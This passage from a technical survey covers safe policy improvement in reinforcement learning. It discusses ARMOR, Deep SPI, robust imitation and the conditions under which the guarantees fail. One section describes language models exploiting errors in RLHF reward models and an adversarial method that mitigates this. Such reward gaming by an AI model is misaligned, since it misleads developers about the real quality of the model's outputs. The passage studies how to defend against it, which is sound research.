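Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ for every tolerance α above c ln(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of models in the class and c is an unspecified constant. The threshold doesn't depend on the amount of data. This is their version of robust policy improvement, in which setting α too high reduces the improvement but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

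If α is exactly at the threshold, the loss against any other policy π† is at most of the order of

( √C(π†) + √C(π_B) ) × V_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(|M|/δ) / N )

C(π) measures how much larger a model's error can be on the states π visits than on those in the log. The two terms correspond to ē(π*) and ē(π_B) in the 2016 bound, and the proof follows the same steps.

By a rough count, the bound is far from practical. The model network has three layers of 512 units, or about half a million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, ln |M| is about 12 million. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only with more than 100 billion records, even ignoring the unknown constant. With α this large and a log of ordinary size, nearly every model would be in the set, and the exact solution would be to keep the baseline. Better measures of a network's complexity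 would reduce these numbers, but the published theorem doesn't use them.

A later analysis, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), avoids counting models when the states can be listed. It sets the tolerance α in proportion to |X|²|A| ln(1/δ) and gives a performance guarantee relative to any other policy. The tolerance therefore still grows with the number of unknown probabilities. For the website grid, |X|²|A| is 5,184, close to the 5,040 free probabilities.

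**The version that runs.** No solver can find the exact worst network, so the practical algorithm replaces the limit α with penalties and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the model and two critics to make the new policy look worse than the baseline, with penalties for misfitting the log and for values that are inconsistent with the model.
2. Move the policy slightly towards actions that the first critic rates above the baseline's.
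3. Simulate both policies in the current model, and add the states they reach to the training data.

The policy's learning rate is a thousand times smaller than the adversary's, so the adversary can adjust to each change in the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that safety can fail if the adversary stays too far from the true worst case.

A safety test used 14 D4RL logs and, as ARMOR's baseline, a copy of a near-expert policy from outside the logs that often took actions missing from them. With suitable settings, ARMOR was no worse than this baseline on all 14 logs and strictly better on five. On 12 of them, the baseline was better than anything ARMOR learned from the log alone, so the method preserved skills it couldn't learn from the data.

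"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is easier to achieve when results are noisy. The setup also favoured safety because the new policy was the baseline plus a learned correction, and it changed very slowly. It could therefore have stayed close to the baseline even with a weak adversary.

A separate experiment raises the same doubt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran ARMOR as an ordinary offline method and stopped the model from acting as an adversary, it often did about as well. On the hopper's medium log, it scored 100.4 without the adversarial model and 101.4 with it. On the half-cheetah's, it scored 56.3 without and 54.2 with. The adversarial model helped more on varied logs, such as the hopper's replay log, where it raised the score from 82.7 to 97.1 and made the results much steadier. They attribute the similar scores to the critics, which they say still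 supply enough pessimism without the adversarial model.

**Baselines with no guaranteed improvement.** Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a company can't keep getting guaranteed improvements by feeding ARMOR's output back in as the new baseline. If the baseline is the best policy in some model M of the set, no other policy can beat it in M, so no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement. This also applies to the 2016 objective. The nominal policy is one such baseline, and they show that the robust policy and the minimax regret policy have no guaranteed improvement either.

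The ten voucher records, for instance, support opposite decisions depending only on what the company already does. A company that leaves customers alone should continue to do so, while one that already sends vouchers should keep sending them, because stopping could lose 4.

### Small steps with a learned model

ATAC and ARMOR learn from a fixed log. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies an agent that keeps collecting data while it learns. The baseline is the agent's current policy, which changes after every update. The method replaces the adversary with a limit on how far the policy can move, so that the latest data remain relevant.

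Each action's new probability must be between 2 − C and C times its old one, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. If C is 1.2 and the company phones 10% of its lapsed customers, the next policy may phone between 8% and 12%. Unlike SPIBB, this rule applies the same limits to well-recorded and poorly recorded actions. With finitely many states and exact values, repeating this update never makes the policy worse and converges to the best policy.

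The agent also learns a model of its environment in a compressed form. A network called an encoder turns each state, such as a screen image, into a shorter description, and the model predicts rewards and transitions between these descriptions. Two losses measure its average errors, L_R for rewards and L_P for transitions, over the states and actions that the current policy produces. The main theorem is

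true improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

ζ = T × ( L_R/γ + K L_P ) × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

T is the average length of an episode, K depends on how sharply rewards and transitions can change between similar descriptions, and D is the largest ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. The average errors can replace the robust MDP's per-state radius because a small step can't take the new policy far from the states where the agent measured those errors.

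But the steps have to be very small. The theorem requires D to be below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 when γ is 0.99, so no action's probability can rise by more than about 1% per update. Even then, ζ can be larger than any possible return. With D = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps, a perfect transition model and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 302, while no return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1.

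The encoder adds a new risk because it can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose an offer would earn 2 on each of 90% of lapsed customers and lose 20 on each of the other 10%. The current policy rarely makes the offer, so the two groups look alike in the data and the encoder gives them the same description. A few early successes with the larger group then lead the agent to make the offer to everyone, for an average loss of 0.2 per customer. Delgrange and colleagues prove that small model losses make such merging unlikely as long as each policy update is small. They also tested a maze with this structure. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that also discourages large policy changes, merged the two critical states and reached a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI kept them apart and reached about 8.

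The practical algorithm adds the model losses to PPO's objective in a way that keeps encoder learning from pushing the policy outside the limit. On 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time, it improved on both PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that uses the same losses without this restriction. Its transition model was also more accurate than DeepMDP's.

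These scores measure how well the agents learned overall, while safe policy improvement is about whether any update made the policy worse. PPO discourages changes beyond its limit, usually 10% or 20%, but doesn't forbid them. The theorem doesn't cover changes of that size at a discount factor of 0.99. One variant trained its policy entirely inside the learned model, which is closer to what a company with a log has to do. It learned something in several games, but its median score was below PPO's and DeepMDP's.

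Another recent proposal, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026), makes the size of each step depend on the evidence for each action. It multiplies an action's estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate and τ² is the expected variance among true advantages. If the two variances are equal, the estimate is halved. This shrinkage makes the policy more cautious about poorly known actions, but the factor is never negative, so an action with a positive estimate remains attractive however little evidence there is for it. The robust update would turn the voucher's estimated gain into a loss, which shrinkage can't do. The method aims for good average performance and has no worst-case guarantee against a baseline.

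### When the rewards are unknown

Sometimes the transitions are well understood, but what people want is uncertain. An engineer may know exactly where each route takes a delivery robot but not how much its owner minds if it drives over gravel. Demonstrations can give the robot some evidence about the rewards but don't fully determine them.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Brown, Niekum and Petrik, shares an author with the 2016 paper and uses the same subtraction. It starts with a posterior distribution over reward functions R and measures a policy by its return minus the demonstrator's, ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R). It maximises the conditional value at risk of this difference, which is its average over the worst cases, where these make up a chosen fraction of the total.

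Suppose each metre of road has a penalty of 1 and each metre of gravel has an unknown penalty between 1 and 5. The demonstrator drives 10 metres on the road and 2 on gravel.

| Route | Road | Gravel | Improvement if gravel costs 1 | Improvement if gravel costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter road, same gravel | 8 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Short cut over gravel | 4 | 5 | +3 | −9 |

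The second route is better by 2 whatever the penalty for gravel, because the unknown penalty cancels when the two routes are compared. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how, in general, the policy imitates the demonstrator where the rewards are uncertain and can do better where they are well known. The regret objective behaves the same way with poorly and well estimated transitions.

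The computation is much easier, though. With known transitions, a policy's return is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The adversary's choice of rewards doesn't change the occupancies, so the problem with a finite sample of reward functions is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The 2016 NP-hardness proof needed an adversary who could change how often each policy visits a state. Subtracting a fixed baseline also makes the problem easier, because minimizing regret against the best policy would still be NP-hard.

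Optimizing the average over the worst cases gives less protection than optimizing the single worst case. If ten reward functions are equally likely and a policy's two worst improvements over the demonstrator are −1 and +2, its average over the worst 20% is +0.5. The policy looks safe by this measure, although there is a 10% chance that it is worse than the demonstrator.

Language models are a much larger application. Developers often train them on human comparisons between pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can then exploit errors in the reward model by producing answers that are overrated, just as the nominal policy exploits errors in the estimated transitions.

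*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes to train the policy against the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons. For a prompt x, an answer a¹ from the new policy and an answer a⁰ from a baseline policy, its objective is

max over π of min over r of { η E[ r(x, a¹) − r(x, a⁰) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r) }

L(r) measures how poorly the reward model r fits the comparisons, and η sets the weight of the worst case. The KL term measures how far the new policy's distribution is from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and keeps the two close. This term is separate from the subtraction of the baseline's reward. On its own, it would limit how far the policy moves without ensuring that the change is an improvement.

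The subtraction is necessary because comparisons don't determine absolute rewards. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, which *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses for robot tasks, the probability that people prefer one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Lowering the reward of every answer to a prompt by 100 therefore leaves L(r) unchanged. Without the subtraction, the adversary could lower rewards this way freely, and the worst case would be uninformative.

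We can also see from the formula why the paper's subtitle is *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given answers.) For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is proportional to π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β), so the reward equals β ln[π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] plus a constant for each prompt. If the order of the maximum and the minimum can be exchanged, we can substitute this into the objective. The constants cancel, and the adversary's problem becomes

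min over r of { −ηβ E[ ln( π_r(a⁰|x) / π_ref(a⁰|x) ) ] + L(r) }

The first term is smallest when π_r gives high probability to the baseline's answers, so the developer can drop the adversary and add ordinary imitation of those answers to the training loss. Imitation is one part of the worst-case calculation here, whereas ATAC turned into pure imitation when it ignored the rewards.

The 2016 safety proof carries over in a weaker form. Suppose the baseline is the reference model, the true reward r* is among the candidates, and the training finds the exact optimum. Comparing the new policy's objective with the baseline's shows that its expected true reward is lower by at most

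[ L(r*) − min over r of L(r) ] / η

A larger η gives stronger protection but makes the policy more conservative. Guaranteeing this protection with a stated probability would require a bound on how badly the true reward can fit the comparisons, which is the role of α in ARMOR.

Both kinds of reward method share the main idea of robust MDPs, which is to judge a policy in unfavourable models that the data allow. They avoid the uncertain transitions that make robust MDPs difficult, because they assume that the transitions are known or that there are none. A language model that answers a single prompt makes one decision, so an error in its reward can't compound over later states. In a long conversation, the user's replies would be uncertain transitions, and the adversary could again change how often each policy reaches a given state.

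## When does the guarantee fail?

The proof that the regret solution is safe assumes only one thing about the data, that the true model P* lies in the uncertainty set Ξ. If it doesn't, the true outcome may be worse than the worst case over Ξ, and a policy with a positive guaranteed improvement can still perform worse than the baseline. The stated error probability δ covers only the chance that an unlucky sample leaves P* outside Ξ. The other causes, described below, can be present in a log of any size.

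### The true model may lie outside the set

The radius formula treats N records as N independent draws. If the company sent all its vouchers in one week, while a competitor was closed, the closure could have affected every record, so the records are not independent. When every pair of records has correlation c, N records carry only as much information about the return rate as N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. With 1,000 records and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 91, so the radius should be 3.3 times as large as the formula gives. Counting independent units, such as weeks or customers, instead of single records corrects this, though a log with a million rows may contain only fifty weeks.

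A wrong description of the state is worse, because more data don't help. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of customer that the log doesn't distinguish. Without a voucher, lapsed customers of both kinds come back at the usual rate of 0.15. A voucher raises the rate to 0.75 for the first kind but annoys the second kind and lowers their rate to 0.05. A random trial then finds an average rate of 0.4. With a million trial records, the error margin is close to zero and the method's guarantee is that the return will rise from 40 to 42, but it actually falls to 39.8. Customers of the first kind soon come back, so the second kind make up more and more of the lapsed customers who receive vouchers. The average rate therefore depends on the policy, and no single rate is correct for the "lapsed" state.

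The state therefore has to include whatever distinguishes the two kinds. In a study of sepsis treatment in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) used 48 clinical variables to group similar patients into 750 clusters. They note that SPIBB's guarantees carry over only if the clusters have the Markov property, meaning that a patient's cluster and treatment determine the probabilities of what comes next. Finer clusters make this more plausible, but each has fewer records and a wider margin.

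The log can also mislead if the people who chose the actions knew something it doesn't record. For example, sales staff may have sent vouchers mainly to customers who had already mentioned coming back. Statisticians call a hidden influence on both the action and the outcome a confounder. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, rule out confounders by assuming that the baseline depended only on the recorded history. They cite other work that instead assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden variable could have influenced the actions.

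Suppose the limit is that customers who would return after a voucher were at most twice as likely to receive one as customers who wouldn't. Then, however many records there are, a recorded return rate of 0.4 is compatible with a true rate of 0.25, at which vouchers only just break even. The analyst can't tell from the log whether a factor of two is large enough, and has to justify it from knowledge of how the staff worked. A randomised trial removes the problem, but the company must then try the untested action on some of its customers.

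### Part of the state is hidden

Sometimes the analyst knows that the state is incomplete but can't observe what is missing. The company can't see which kind of customer it is dealing with, though it can learn something from whether earlier vouchers worked. Simão and colleagues use this kind of history to extend SPIBB to partially observed processes. They treat the recent history as the state, giving each combination of the baseline's memory and the current observation its own row in the table of counts, and then run SPIBB as usual.

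The guarantee holds only if every history longer than k steps exactly matches some history of at most k steps, with the same expected reward and the same probabilities for what follows, whatever the action. The safety bound then has the same form as before, with 2^|Z| in place of 2^|X|, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. The exponent is smaller because each new history is the old one plus a single observation.

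A controller that remembers the last k observations can need (|Z| + 1)^k memory settings. With ten possible observations (|Z| = 10), this is 121 settings for k = 2 and 1,331 for k = 3, so each extra step of memory spreads the logged data over about eleven times as many states.

The tests covered three standard problems, with 500 datasets of each size. In a maze that nearly satisfies the assumption for k = 2, SPIBB was reliable even with a threshold of five records, and only the average of the worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline. The other two problems violate the assumption for every k. In one, a voicemail machine has to save or delete a message based on unreliable answers about what the user wants. When the baseline didn't use earlier observations, SPIBB's policy could be significantly worse than the baseline, and raising the threshold from 5 to 50 didn't fix this.

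More data didn't fix the problem either. As the log grew, SPIBB had enough records to stop copying the baseline, which randomised, and it settled on a deterministic policy with a lower return than the baseline's. Randomising can partly make up for missing memory. Remembering one more observation made the improvement reliable, although the assumption was still false. This result is encouraging, but it comes from small problems, and the method gives no way to determine how much memory is enough.

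### The environment changes

The guarantee can fail if the transition probabilities change after the log is collected. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far a policy's return can drift. When the rewards stay the same, the bound is the simulation lemma with successive episodes as the two models, and the paper gives an example that reaches it. If each transition distribution changes by an L1 distance of at most ε from one episode to the next, the company's return changes by at most 200ε. A drift of 0.001 per episode, which is too small to notice, could therefore change the return by 2 after ten episodes, as much as vouchers were supposed to add.

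Widening every margin to allow for the largest possible drift would rule out almost any change of policy. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's return follows a smooth trend, and forecast it. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode, and do the same for the baseline.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each series of estimates and extend it to a future episode.
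3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, many times over, to create alternative histories. The spread of their forecasts gives a confidence interval.
4. Adopt the new policy only if the lower limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the baseline's.

The table compares SPIN with a similar method that assumes the environment doesn't change, using a simulated recommender system in which users' interests vary with the seasons. A violation means the method adopted a policy worse than the baseline, and the target violation rate was at most 5%.

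| Speed of change | Violations, no change assumed | Violations, SPIN | Improvement, no change assumed | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The method that ignores change was most at risk when change was slow. Slow change leaves the confidence intervals narrow but centred on an outdated value, whereas fast change makes the estimates noisy and widens the intervals, so the method usually keeps the baseline.

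SPIN gave up about a quarter of the improvement when nothing was changing, and slightly exceeded its target at the higher speeds of change. Its confidence intervals are only proven correct as the number of episodes grows without limit. It also can't handle sudden jumps, or changes that the company's own actions cause. If customers learn to let their accounts lapse because vouchers always follow, the past trend won't predict the future.

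SPIN's last step shares the weakness of the accept-or-reject test because it compares the worst forecast for the new policy with the best forecast for the baseline. A recession that hurts both policies equally would make both forecasts less certain and could lead SPIN to reject a clearly better policy. Forecasting the difference between the policies' returns should avoid this, since the shared trend would cancel.

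### An uncertain baseline

Both the regret objective and SPIBB need the baseline's action probabilities. A company may have only a record of what its staff did, without any written rule. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the obvious estimate, the share of visits to state x in which the staff chose action a:

π̂_B(a|x) = N(x, a) / N(x)

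The loss against the true baseline then has two parts: the new policy's loss against the estimated baseline, and the estimated baseline's loss against the true one. The usual SPIBB theorem limits the first. For the second, they add

2R_max/(1 − γ) × √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the permitted loss ζ, and the probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. Here N is the number of recorded histories. Individual records don't count separately, because where a history goes next depends on where it has already been. No setting of the algorithm can shrink this term. Otherwise an analyst could take an empty log, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of matching that policy.

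For the company, with two states, two actions and δ′ = 0.025, the added term falls to 2 only after about 33,000 customer histories. The proof also uses the SPIBB theorem loosely. The theorem requires a baseline fixed before the data arrive, but the proof applies it to a baseline estimated from those data, on the grounds that this policy could have produced the log.

In practice, the harm from estimating the baseline depends on the amount of data. In a simulated helicopter task with 1,000 datasets of each size, Simão and colleagues compared SPIBB using the true baseline with SPIBB using a neural network's estimate of it. With 10,000 recorded transitions, using the estimate lowered the share of policies that beat the true baseline from 99% to 97%. With 3,000, it lowered the share from 93% to 58%. Soft-SPIBB did better, but its share on the smaller datasets still fell from 99% to 76%.

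The company could also require an improvement over every baseline its staff might be following, but this can leave it with no safe choice. If it doesn't know whether its staff currently send vouchers, no policy meets this requirement given the ten trial records, because either sending vouchers or leaving customers alone could turn out to be worse than the other. The regret solution was always safe because the company could fall back on the baseline, which it can't do without knowing what the baseline is.

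Even a known baseline causes trouble if people keep returning to it after the switch. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a software tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. In their model, a person follows the recommendation with probability θ and the baseline otherwise:

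π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_B

They show that even rare deviations can make the mixture arbitrarily worse than both policies. Take a two-step plan that earns 12 if staff follow both steps, against 10 for the baseline. If they take the first step and then go back to the old routine, the company loses 100. With θ = 0.95 at each step, the average return is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100) = 6.6

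A guarantee for the plan itself is then worth little, because nobody carries out the plan as written. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet include θ in the optimisation. The problem remains an ordinary MDP, and the solution here would be to keep the baseline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe extensions in which θ is uncertain or the baseline is not entirely known. The drawback is a more modest recommendation, and the analyst needs some idea of how often people will follow it.

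### Ten rounds at 95%

A confidence level of 95% applies to one uncertainty set. Comparing ten policies against the same set needs no correction because, if P* is in the set, all ten guaranteed improvements hold at once. The risk grows each time the company collects new data, builds a new set and replaces its policy. As in Thomas's correction, ten rounds at δ = 0.05 allow a total failure probability of up to 0.5. The same bound applies when an analyst tries ten different error functions on one log and reports the one that leads to approval of the vouchers.

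Using fresh data in every round would lower the limit on the chance of at least one failure in ten rounds only from 50% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The main benefit of fresh data is that it keeps the 5% limit valid in each round. If a test reuses records that helped to choose the candidate policy, even the 50% limit no longer holds. Chandak and colleagues still reuse test data from earlier rounds, because independent tests would need too much data. They found the resulting error negligible compared with the error from ignoring change over time, but this supports reusing data only in simulations like theirs.

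Correcting for the number of rounds widens the margins only slightly when they come from the radius formula. For the website grid, setting δ to 0.005 in each of ten rounds brings the total back to 0.05 and widens the margins by 3.4%. A company that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can use 0.025 in the first, 0.0125 in the second, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds 0.05, although later rounds need increasingly strong evidence. Permitted losses also add up, so ten rounds that each allow a loss of ζ can leave the company 10ζ below where it started.

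*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) shows the limits of a good test record. Its learner may decline to choose an action for some people, leaving the choice to the baseline. A separate part of the data tests the resulting policy. The error rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. Each repetition used the procedure only once, so the results don't show what would happen if a company used it repeatedly.

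### Harm behind a good average

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one average return, so the new policy can still do worse than the baseline for some customers or on a second objective, such as cost.

Satija and colleagues give each objective its own reward function and its own guarantee. The user chooses weights for the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum under two conditions. In every state, the new policy must have a non-negative advantage over the baseline for each objective in the nominal model, and it must stay within Soft-SPIBB's budget ε. (Doubts about Soft-SPIBB's proof may therefore carry over.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in each objective is then at most

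εv_max/(1 − γ)

from every starting state, where v_max is the largest possible value. This also protects any group that the state description identifies. Adding objectives hardly widens the margins, which grow with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

In tests on 100 random grids, an agent had to reach a goal quickly without spending more time in pits than the baseline did. Maximising the weighted sum alone often made one of the two objectives worse, however much data there was. The new method kept the rate of such failures below the 10% limit when ε was small. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the smallest budget in the main comparison, its bound on the loss is as large as v_max.

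The sepsis study used records of about 21,000 intensive-care patients. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely tried. In 722 of the 750 clusters, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 clusters, often in large doses, while one of the new method's policies recommended them in 93.

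| Policy | Weight on survival, on avoiding rare treatments | Estimated survival score | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 1, 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1, 0 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1, 1 | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The policy in the last row has a much higher survival score than those in the second and third rows, and it also beats the doctors on both objectives. The method's search therefore missed a better policy when the user asked only for survival, so the second and third rows do not establish that the extra protection removes almost all of the gain in survival. All the scores are estimates from old records that may contain confounders, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

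A company may have thousands of candidate policies and several objectives. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) separates a goal, which the company wants to raise, from guardrails, which must not fall below set limits. The usual corrections are splitting the data, which leaves less for both choosing and testing, and a Bonferroni correction, which makes every bound wide because it divides the permitted error among all the candidates and guardrails. SNPL instead adds random noise when it draws up a short list, so that no single record has much influence on which policies are chosen. It can then use the whole dataset again to test the short list, with a moderate correction.

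The main test used data from a technology company's text-message experiment and 2,949 candidate policies. User retention could not fall, and costs could rise by at most 50%. With about 12,000 observations and a guarantee valid for any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the other methods. None of the policies it chose violated these limits. But on synthetic data with clearer effects, SNPL found an acceptable policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction. SNPL also handles only one decision per person and requires the probabilities with which the experiment assigned treatments.

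Small groups are hard to protect with any of these methods. Error margins for a group with 1% of the customers are about ten times as wide as for all customers, so the company may have to keep the baseline for that group or accept an improvement it can't verify. The company also has to think of the group in advance, and a guardrail can't protect people whom the data don't identify.

### A bad baseline

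If a hospital's current protocol saves 60 patients in 100 and the best possible one would save 90, a new protocol that saves 61 is safe by the definition used here. With more data, the hospital could measure that improvement more precisely, but 61 still wouldn't be a good result. The hospital can instead require an absolute minimum, like Thomas and colleagues' ρ₋, but if no protocol meets that minimum, it still has to choose a protocol for its patients.
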